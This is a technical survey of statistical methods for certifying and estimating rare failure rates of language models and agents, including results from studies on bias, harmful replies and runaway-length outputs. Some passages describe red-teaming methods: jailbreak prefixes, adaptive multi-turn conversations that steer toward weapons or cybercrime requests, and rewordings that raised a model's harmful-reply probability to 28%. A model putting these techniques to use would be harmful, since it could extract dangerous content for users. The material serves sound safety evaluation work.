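The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the probability that a particular system meets the limit. That probability also depends on how common good systems are. Suppose developers run 2,995 tests on each of 1,000 models. Of these, 900 have a failure rate just above the limit of one in 1,000, and the other 100 have a rate of one in 10,000. About 45 of the bad models and 74 of the good ones pass. The procedure has wrongly certified only 45 of the 1,000 models, which is within the promised 5%, but those 45 make up 38% of the certified models.

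The certificate bounds only the average failure rate over P, so the system could still fail every time on a rare prompt. A prompt that makes up one in 10,000 draws has a 74% chance of never appearing in 2,995 tests.

### What invalidates a certificate

The formulas require independent tests. A tester who draws 100 prompts and samples 30 replies to each has 3,000 replies but fewer than 3,000 independent tests. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the extra replies add no information, and seeing no failures supports an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. Prompts that are slight variations on one template cause the same problem. Counting each independently drawn prompt as one test avoids it.

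Retesting on the same prompts after a fix is another mistake. Suppose a developer finds three failures in 2,995 tests, adds a filter that blocks those three prompts, and runs the tests again. The second run is clean, but the failure rate on new prompts has hardly changed. The developer needs a new sample, but even with new samples, each further attempt gives the model another chance to pass by luck. A model whose failure rate stays just above the limit has a 5% chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing at least once in 14 rounds is 51%.

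Choosing among many models has the same effect. If a company tests 20 models that all fail slightly too often, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The usual correction is to divide δ by the number of models, rounds or properties. Because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, correcting for 20 models raises the number of tests per model only from 2,995 to 5,989. Checking a million properties of one model would take less than six times as many tests as checking one, and the company can use the same sample for all of them. The correction works only if the company counts every attempt, including those that failed.

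The judge's mistakes also affect the limit. Suppose the judge misses 20% of failures at random and never raises a false alarm. It then detects failures at a rate of 0.8p, so 2,995 tests without a detected failure show only that 0.8p ≤ 0.001, or p ≤ 0.00125. Bringing the limit on p back down to 0.001 takes 3,744 tests without a detected failure.

In practice, the developer also has to estimate the judge's 20% miss rate. If the judge missed 20 of 100 known failures, its true miss rate is at most 29%, with 97.5% confidence. Combining this bound with a 97.5% confidence bound from the 2,995 tests gives p ≤ 0.0017 at 95% confidence overall.

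More tests don't help if the judge always misses the same kind of failure. Imagine a chatbot that fails on 1% of prompts, and a judge that misses 20% of those failures because they are in languages it can't read. The developer trains the chatbot until the judge finds no more failures. All the remaining failures are in those languages, so the judge now misses 100% of them. A new round of tests finds no failures and supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, or 0.125% after correcting for the old miss rate, while the true rate is 0.2%.

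False alarms make the measured failure rate too high. If the judge wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, no number of tests can certify a failure rate of one in a million unless people review the flagged replies.

### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Software engineers met these limits long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, whose failure probability traditionally had to be 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ over a mission of one to ten hours. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours runs for 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it fails. Even a test of 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

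Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first and the sixth bug removed, and the logarithm of the rate fell roughly linearly. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

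They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Developers can also speed up chatbot testing by running thousands of copies at once. But certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion tests, which is nearly ten years of traffic for a chatbot that answers ten requests a second, and a judge would have to assess every reply.

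Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability have scientific justification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* attributes a similar argument about ultrahigh reliability to Littlewood and Strigini in 1993. It also notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, although another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultrahigh reliability.

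One reply is that engineers usually have evidence before testing, such as proofs about some components or years of experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing and is hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer instead states one belief and assumes the worst about everything else.

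Suppose the engineer believes with probability π that the system never fails on inputs from P. In the worst case, the remaining probability, 1 − π, sits just above ε, because among systems that violate the limit, those are the likeliest to pass. After n clean tests,

Pr(p > ε) ≤ (1 − π)(1 − ε)ⁿ / [π + (1 − π)(1 − ε)ⁿ].

This is a probability about the particular system, unlike a confidence level. An engineer who starts with π = 90% needs 747 clean tests to bring it down to 5% for ε = 10⁻³. Starting with π = 50% requires 2,943 tests, and starting with π = 10% requires 5,140, which is more than the standard method requires.

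The belief has to be about a rate well below ε. A belief that the system never fails is usually false for sampled text, as explained earlier, but a 90% belief that p is at most ε/10 works nearly as well and leads to 830 tests. A 90% belief that p ≤ ε is useless because, in the worst case, the good systems fail at a rate of exactly ε and the bad ones just above it, and no number of tests without failures can distinguish them.

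The method still requires a very large number of tests when the target failure rate is very low. For ε = 10⁻⁹ and π = 90%, the engineer needs about 750 million. Three million would be enough only if the engineer were already 94.99% sure before testing, and almost all of the final confidence would then come from the prior evidence.

Knowing the steps that lead to a failure can reduce the number of trials needed by far more. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators divide the task into milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent doesn't reach any of them in ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, its chance of passing all four in one uninterrupted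 run is at most six in 100,000. Forty unsuccessful attempts at the whole task would only show that this chance is at most 8.8%.

The risk over many attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the start, this record is enough to certify at most a 1% chance that it completes the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, the record is enough to certify the same limit for only 10 attempts.

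These figures assume that the agent can't skip a milestone and that its chance of passing one is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever happened earlier. The tests don't check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden factor determines whether all the attempts in a series succeed or all fail. The chance of passing two milestones then equals the chance of passing one, rather than the square of that chance.

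### Certificates for language models

Several groups have used Clopper–Pearson intervals to certify language models. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's replies show bias when prompts differ only in the gender or race they mention. They used 250 sets of prompts about professions and 48 about racial stereotypes. For each set, they drew 50 random prefixes, placed each before every prompt in the set, and computed a 95% interval for the probability of unbiased replies. The prefixes were random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts designed to get around a model's safety training) or, for models with public weights, a jailbreak with noise added to the model's internal representation of it.

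Without a prefix, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B gave unbiased replies to the gender prompts at least 99.5% of the time. With prefixes made from mixtures of jailbreaks, the average interval for the probability of bias was 58–78% for Mistral, 33–56% for GPT-3.5, 4–20% for GPT-4 and 0–8% for Claude. Each certificate covers one set of prompts and one distribution of prefixes. Chaudhary and colleagues describe it as a statement about average behavior, not about every prefix.

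The judge adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. For the gender prompts, its verdicts matched people's perception of bias in 76% of cases. If it misjudged the other 24% of replies in the tests, the resulting error could be three times the width of Claude's interval.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certified failure rates for whole conversations. For each of 68 harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, they generated 100 related but less harmful questions. A random process picks five of these questions to form a conversation. In one version, it picks them regardless of content and adds a jailbreak to each with 20% probability. In two others, each question is similar in meaning to the one before, and one of these two versions requires the last question to be close to the harmful request. An adaptive version moves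 toward the request when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

For each request and version, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply revealed the harmful information. The table gives the median 95% interval for the probability that a conversation contains a harmful reply. Each conversation counts as one test, so dependence between its turns does not invalidate the interval.

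| Model | Weapons, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The lower limits are strong evidence of danger. For DeepSeek-R1, the typical certificate puts the probability of a harmful reply about cybercrime above 72%. The upper limits are much weaker evidence of safety. Nova Premier's interval of 0–7.1% is what 50 tests with no failures give. That is the best possible result, but it is still consistent with a harmful reply in one conversation out of 14.

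The results also depend heavily on the tested distribution. Claude's typical interval for cybercrime rises from 2.8–20.5% to 19.5–46.7% when the process adapts to refusals, although both versions draw on the same questions. The experiment produced over 1,600 intervals for six models. At 95% confidence each, about 80 could be wrong, so the medians are more trustworthy than any single striking result.

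*Lumos* (2025) makes such tests easier to write by providing a programming language in which a short program defines the distribution and one command sets the confidence and the number of samples. Precision at low failure rates is still a problem. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that both sets of certificates lack resolution for rare events, and so does OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic prompts. Importance sampling can reduce this problem by drawing more tests from where failures are common and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

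### Choosing a filter with a guaranteed risk

A developer can also use random samples to adjust a system until it meets a target. Conformal risk control uses examples with known outcomes to choose a setting, such as the cut-off of a filter. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply it to toxic language. The model writes several candidate replies to a prompt, an automatic scorer rates each one's toxicity, and the system releases only a reply that scores below the cut-off λ. If no candidate does, it declines to answer. The scorer's ratings may differ from people's, so the developer has to find a λ that keeps toxicity low by human ratings.

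The method limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. At level 0.9, this is the average toxicity over the worst 10% of cases. For each prompt, the method uses the highest human rating among all candidates below the cut-off, so the limit holds whichever of these the system releases. Raising λ can only let more candidates through, so it can never lower the risk.

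The procedure starts with the strictest cut-off and loosens it step by step, computing an upper confidence limit on the CVaR each time. It keeps the last cut-off before this limit exceeds the target. It needs no correction for testing many cut-offs, because it can choose an unsafe cut-off only if it first accepts the strictest unsafe one, and that happens only if the confidence limit at that step is below the true CVaR.

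Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection, and generated 40 replies to each with Llama 2 7B. They chose the cut-off at 95% confidence using 6,000 prompts and checked it on the other 4,000. The CVaR stayed within the targets, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it served as the automatic scorer. The experiment therefore supports the statistics but doesn't test how well the method works when human raters disagree.

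The preferred version of the method relies on a normal approximation, so its 95% confidence is exact only in the limit of large samples. Two alternatives are valid for any sample size, but their cut-offs are stricter, so the model has to write more candidates before one qualifies. All three assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this by updating the cut-off over time. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) bounds a different quantity, the number of replies a model can generate before an unsafe one appears.

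A limit on CVaR also implies a limit on a failure rate. If the worst 10% of prompts have an average toxicity of at most 0.15, they contribute at most 0.015 to the average over all prompts. Prompts rated 0.5 or more can therefore make up at most 3% of the total, since 3% of 0.5 is 0.015. The 0.15 limit was the strictest target that Chen and colleagues tested, and 100 tests without a failure could also have supported a 3% limit on the failure rate.

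## Estimating small probabilities by sampling where failures are common

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the true rate could be just below the limit or a thousand times lower. To estimate the rate itself, a tester has to observe failures. If a system fails with probability p, the share of failures in n random tests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which is about 1/√(np) when p is small. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, that means about 10⁸ random tests.

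Nearly all of these samples are harmless and add little information. Importance sampling and related methods avoid most of them.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal distribution R, under which failures are more common than under the tested distribution P. Let B(x) be 1 if input x leads to the bad event and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by R(x) doesn't change the failure probability:

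p = Σ P(x)B(x) = Σ R(x) · [P(x)/R(x)] · B(x).

The right-hand side is the average of [P(x)/R(x)] · B(x) when x comes from R. The tester therefore draws n inputs from R, weights each failure by the density ratio P(x)/R(x), and divides the sum of the weights by n. If R makes an input 1,000 times more likely than P does, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as R can produce every failing input that P can. The same identity works for random replies to a fixed prompt, where it gives the per-query failure probability f(x).

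Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks a chatbot to convert a drug dose between units, and the chatbot gets 1% of these conversions dangerously wrong. If it makes no other mistakes, p = 10⁻⁶. A tester who suspects the problem draws half the prompts from dose conversions and half from everything else. Dose conversions are then 5,000 times as common as under P, so each failure has a weight of 1/5,000. In 20,000 tests, about 10,000 prompts are dose conversions and about 100 of them fail. The estimate is (100/5,000)/20,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative standard error of about 10%. Sampling from P would need 5,000 times as many tests for the same precision.

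The variance of the estimate shows what makes a good proposal:

Var = (1/n) · [Σ P(x)²/R(x) − p²], where the sum runs over all failing inputs.

The sum becomes large if R rarely produces a failing input that is fairly common under P. It is smallest when R is the distribution of failing inputs under P, R(x) = P(x)B(x)/p. Every weight then equals p, the variance is zero, and a single sample gives p exactly. Constructing this ideal proposal would require already knowing p and all the failing inputs. Practical methods try to approximate it by making every kind of failure more likely by similar factors.

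One way to find a proposal distribution is to study a weaker system. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated humanoid. The finished agents failed too rarely to train a failure predictor, so the researchers trained one on the failures of earlier, less reliable versions and used it to choose the test conditions. They estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than with random tests. The speedup depends on the finished agent failing in situations similar to those where earlier versions failed.

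### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the chatbot also reveals private data on nine prompts in a million, none of them about drug doses. The true failure probability is now 10⁻⁵. The tester doesn't know about the leaks and uses the same proposal as before. Prompts on other subjects are half as common under R as under P, so any leak the tester found would have a weight of 2. But the expected number of leaks in 20,000 tests is only 0.09.

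| Leaks in the sample | Chance | Estimate | Compared with the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | about 10⁻⁶ | 10 times too low |
| One | 8% | about 10⁻⁴ | 10 times too high |

If no leak appears, all the observed failures have the same small weight, and the tester calculates a standard error of 10⁻⁷. The true standard error is 3 × 10⁻⁵, 300 times as large and larger than 20,000 random tests would give. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because the occasional sample with a leak gives an estimate that is far too high.

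Defensive sampling, a common safeguard, mixes a share λ of the original distribution P into the proposal so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. This limits how far a single failure can distort the estimate, but it doesn't reveal failures missing from the sample. In the example, no weight exceeds 2 even without the safeguard. The tester can still apply the zero-failure formula to the 10,000 prompts on other subjects and conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 3 in 10,000 prompts on those subjects lead to a failure. This limit is correct, but 300 times the importance sampling estimate.

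Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). Long replies make it worse, because the density ratio of a reply is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If a proposal makes each token of a 100-token reply 10% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 14,000 times as likely. Two harmful replies can therefore have very different weights even if the proposal differs only slightly from the original model at each token.

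### A less safe version of the model as the proposal

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular query. The queries were 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection, without any jailbreaks. A second language model scored each reply on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

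They first measured the effect of repeated sampling by generating one reply to each query with greedy decoding and 10,000 at temperature 1. The table shows the share of queries that led to at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
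| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of queries with a harmful reply rises from 5 to about 230. A query counts if even one of its 10,000 replies is harmful, so the model may still refuse it almost every time.

Rare mistakes by the judge also matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, these false alarms alone would put 63% of queries in the right-hand column. The judge must have done better than that on Olmo-3-7B's replies, because only 17.9% of queries are in that column. However, its accuracy may differ between models.

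Angell and colleagues propose sampling from a less safe version of the model under test. They change the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and adjustable settings control how far it departs from the original. A stronger change produces harmful replies more often, but these replies also differ more from the harmful replies the original model would give, so the importance weights vary more.

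They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method. They sample replies from versions with random settings and weight each harmful reply by its density ratio, so that the weighted replies represent the original model's failures. They then pick the settings that give the weighted replies the highest average log-probability. The version with these settings is the closest one available to the ideal proposal, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. They use a tenth of the queries to choose one proposal for each model, then apply it to all of them.

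With 1,000 samples per query, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 random samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also tested harmless but leading questions, 20 that invite flattery and 20 that invite made-up facts. The method reduced the number of samples needed more for flattery, which was the rarer behavior. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on models they can reach only through a company's interface.

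The smallest estimates remain unverified. If f(x) is 10⁻⁴, 10,000 random samples contain one harmful reply on average, and finding exactly one is consistent with any probability from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues excluded queries for which random sampling found no harmful reply, so the comparison leaves out the rarest failures. For one query to Phi-4, they estimate a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small for any feasible random test to check.

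Because each estimate takes little compute, the researchers could also examine how much the wording of a query matters. They used the model Grok-3 to reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each. For one query, a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 28%.

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, but direct sampling confirmed that it is large. In a test with 100 queries and 100 samples for each version, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of their worst rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some rewordings lost part of the original meaning, such as one that left out the query's mention of tricking a store into giving a refund. Even so, a low f(x) for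 one wording is weak evidence that a model will handle other wordings safely.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest f(x) among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so the first group contained other versions of almost every query in the second. The result doesn't show that such predictions work for new topics.

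Yang and colleagues estimate much lower probabilities by training the proposal. They start with a copy of the model and adjust its weights to make the event more common, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. This requires no examples of the event, whereas Angell and colleagues need some harmful replies to choose their settings. Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters.

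The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, with training included, for events defined by the presence of particular tokens and with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value.

### Failures with a common feature

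When the inputs are random too, the proposal can favor features that failing inputs share. Wu and Hilton, for example, construct proposals over random prompts and compare the resulting estimates with ones based on a model's activations. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, look for such features in school-level math problems. They made nine templates from GSM8K, a standard collection of these problems, and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Three models answered every problem several times, and a problem counted as a failure only if the majority answer was wrong or there was a tie.

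The failures were concentrated on particular numbers. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43.

Kim and colleagues also use the cross-entropy method, but apply it to the inputs. They start by choosing all names and numbers with equal probability. After each of ten rounds, they raise the probability of values that occurred in failures, weighting each failure by its density ratio. They then mix in 10% to 50% of the original distribution as a safeguard and estimate the failure rate from the weighted samples.

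This reduced the number of samples needed for a given precision by a factor of 156 in the best case, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single template. In all other cases, the factor was between about 1 and 17. It was close to 1 when failures were common and spread over many values, as with a template on which Gemini failed 2.6% of the time.

These factors somewhat overstate what a tester could expect in practice. Kim and colleagues knew the failure rates almost exactly because they could run every version of each problem, and they reported only settings for which the 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate in 98% to 100% of repetitions. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't discard the settings that give misleading intervals. The method also requires some failures in the initial samples. When a million samples contained none, Kim and colleagues used the standard binomial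 bound, which gave an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Testers can also approach a rare failure through a series of less severe outcomes. This requires a score that measures how close an outcome comes to failure. Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ be the events that the score exceeds higher and higher thresholds, with Aₘ the failure itself. Each event includes the next, so

Pr(Aₘ) = Pr(A₁) · Pr(A₂ | A₁) · … · Pr(Aₘ | Aₘ₋₁).

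A probability of one in a million thus becomes a product of six probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate.

Au and Beck published this method for engineering problems in 2001 as subset simulation. Multilevel splitting is a closely related method. The tester begins with N random inputs, sets the first threshold so that 10% of them score above it, and keeps those. The tester then makes small random changes to the kept inputs to produce new ones, accepting a change only if the score stays above the threshold. An additional acceptance rule keeps the inputs distributed as they would be under P, given that they score above the threshold. Once there are N inputs again, the tester sets the next threshold and repeats these steps.

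With N = 1,000, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 5,500 evaluations. The relative standard error would be about 23% if all the samples were independent, and random sampling would need about 19 million evaluations for the same precision. The true error is larger because the new inputs resemble the ones they came from.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied multilevel splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019). They estimated how often a classifier mislabels an image after random changes to it. Their score was the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same method as part of an estimator for language models.

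The stages help only if a high score means that an input is close to a failure. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves on a single string of 20 hexadecimal characters. If it replies normally to every other string, however similar to the bad one, the score cannot guide the search.

Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, applies subset simulation to chatbots using only prompts and the replies to them. They study two failures that waste computing power: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Their repetition score is 0 if no sequence of two to four tokens occurs twice and approaches 1 as the reply becomes more repetitive. A score of at least 0.99 counts as a failure.

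To make small changes to a prompt possible, the method represents it by 200 normally distributed random numbers. A fixed rule turns these numbers into 40 tokens, using the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) of a language model called the surrogate. The surrogate can be the model under test or a different one.

The table shows how they estimated the probability of a repetitive reply from Qwen3-14B, with the same model as the surrogate.

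| Prompts in the set | New evaluations | Next threshold | Share of the set that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 0.382 | 10% |
| Score at least 0.382 | 900 | 0.566 | 10% |
| Score at least 0.566 | 900 | 0.646 | 10% |
| Score at least 0.646 | 900 | 0.990 | 41% |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, from 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have produced only 1.5 failures on average. The last factor, 0.41, is so large because replies with a score of 0.646 are often already on the way to endless repetition. Similarly, Eshra and colleagues found that when they raised the length limit to as much as 100,000 tokens, replies that had failed to stop tended to run to the new limit.

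All ten models tested, each with public weights, produced both failures. In 16 of 40 cases, the failure was common enough to estimate its probability from 200 random prompts. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200.

They also tested two commercial models from early 2026, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

| Model and reasoning effort | Minimum length of a failing reply | Estimated probability | Evaluations |
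|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻² | 1,900 |

The results can't be used to rank the two models because their reasoning settings differ. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have received no text. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to ordinary questions. The blocked share fell to about 30% by the last stage, as the procedure moved toward prompts that pass the filter. The Claude estimates therefore describe the model and its filter together.

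Eshra and colleagues checked the method by running it five times in each of four cases and comparing the results with random sampling. In every case, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from random sampling, as did most of the individual estimates. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover and consider much lower estimates unvalidated.

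Tied scores can also bias the estimates. In two runs with a simpler prompt distribution, based on 100 random numbers instead of 200, the threshold sometimes failed to rise from one stage to the next. After 5,500 evaluations, neither run had produced a usable estimate.

### How the estimate changes with the prompt distribution

RareTrap estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate, because each surrogate defines a different distribution of prompts. The table compares estimates based on the tested model's own embeddings with those based on Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings.

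| Tested model | Failure | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Long reply | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Long reply | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Long reply | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Repetition | 0.041% | 0.61% |

Neither choice consistently gives the higher estimate. The estimates also vary with prompt length. For Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings, the estimated probability of a repetitive reply was 0.37% for prompts of 20 tokens, 0.041% for 40 and 1.2% for 80. Sampling error may explain part of this uneven pattern, but probably not the nearly 30-fold difference between 40 and 80 tokens.

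Eshra and colleagues stress that changing the prompt distribution changes the quantity being estimated. A model's failure rate depends on the distribution, so better sampling would not uncover a single true rate. Testing several models on the same distribution allows a fair comparison, but the resulting rates don't estimate how often the failures occur with real users.

### Following promising partial replies

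For a fixed prompt, the stages can be points within the reply. A program generates many replies at once, pauses after a certain number of tokens, copies the partial replies that seem to be heading toward a failure, and drops some of the others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) selects partial replies with learned "twist functions", which estimate how high the finished reply will score. In August 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues extended this approach to rare events in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. Yang and colleagues point out that learning twist functions for a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, which are hard to obtain when it is rare.

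*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training. Every token comes from the original model, and each partial reply has a weight that represents its share of the total probability. Each time generation pauses, the program sorts the partial replies into groups, for example by the model's internal representations, and gives each group about the same number of copies without changing the group's total weight.

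Suppose that 2 of 100 partial replies look dangerous. Each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01, so the two dangerous-looking replies have a total weight of 0.02. The program replaces those two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and keeps 50 of the harmless-looking replies, each with a weight of 0.0196. If 5 of the 50 copies end in a failure and no other reply does, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

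Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for any way of grouping the replies, so poor groups only make it less precise. Testers can also reuse the samples if they change the definition of a failure, because the procedure doesn't aim them at one failure through a separate proposal. But failures that begin with a harmless-looking partial reply are still a problem. In the example, each would have 49 times the weight of a failure from the dangerous group, so the estimate would be too low whenever the sample contained none of them.

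Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, work with complete texts instead. They studied TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and looked for stories that would be too hard for children to read. At each step, their program cuts a story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors difficult text. After many steps, the stories follow a distribution proportional to

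P(y) · exp(−λs(y)),

where s(y) is the reading difficulty of story y and λ sets how strongly the rule favors easy or difficult text. Dorman and colleagues ran the program with 20 values of λ and combined the results with ordinary samples, using density ratios to recover the original distribution.

Dorman and colleagues could estimate probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling allowed, using as many generated tokens as about four million ordinary stories. Many of the hardest "stories" were nonsense in which one syllable repeats dozens of times. The lowest estimates are uncertain, and some differed by nearly 100% between half of the steps and all of them. Dorman and colleagues still consider these estimates likely to have the right order of magnitude.

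The method also needs a score that rises gradually toward the failure. It changes a text in small steps, so it may never reach a very different kind of failure. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it didn't find any of the events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

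## Extrapolating from observed risk to rarer failures

Unlike importance sampling and the staged methods, extrapolation can estimate the risk of a failure without producing it. The tester measures risk where it is high enough to measure, finds a trend, and extends it to failures too rare to appear in the test. The forecast assumes that the trend continues, and a confidence level doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

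Researchers have extrapolated two kinds of trend for language models. The highest failure probability in a set of queries rises as the set grows, and a single prompt's failure probability falls as a less safe model gradually turns into the model under test.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst of n deployment queries will be when a developer can test only a much smaller number, m. They use each query's failure probability, f(x), which is informative even when every sampled reply is harmless. A query that fails once in 200 attempts and one that fails once in a billion will probably both pass a single test, but the first is much stronger evidence that failures will occur in deployment.

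The tester measures f(x) for each of the m queries and turns it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log f(x)),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with f(x) and can be any number, so a straight line drawn through the scores never leads to a probability above 1. The inverse formula is f(x) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The tester then takes the ten highest scores and estimates the survival probability S(ψ) for each, which is the share of all queries with a higher score. Ordinary least squares gives the line

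log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), is the one at which S equals 1/n. Solving for it gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints this equation with a minus sign before b, which is a slip.)

Suppose the line passes through a score of −2.0 for the top 1% of queries and −1.5 for the top 0.1%. Then a is −4.6, b is −13.8, and each tenfold increase in n raises the score by 0.5.

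| Share of queries with a higher score | Score | Failure probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.0 | 0.06% | Evaluation |
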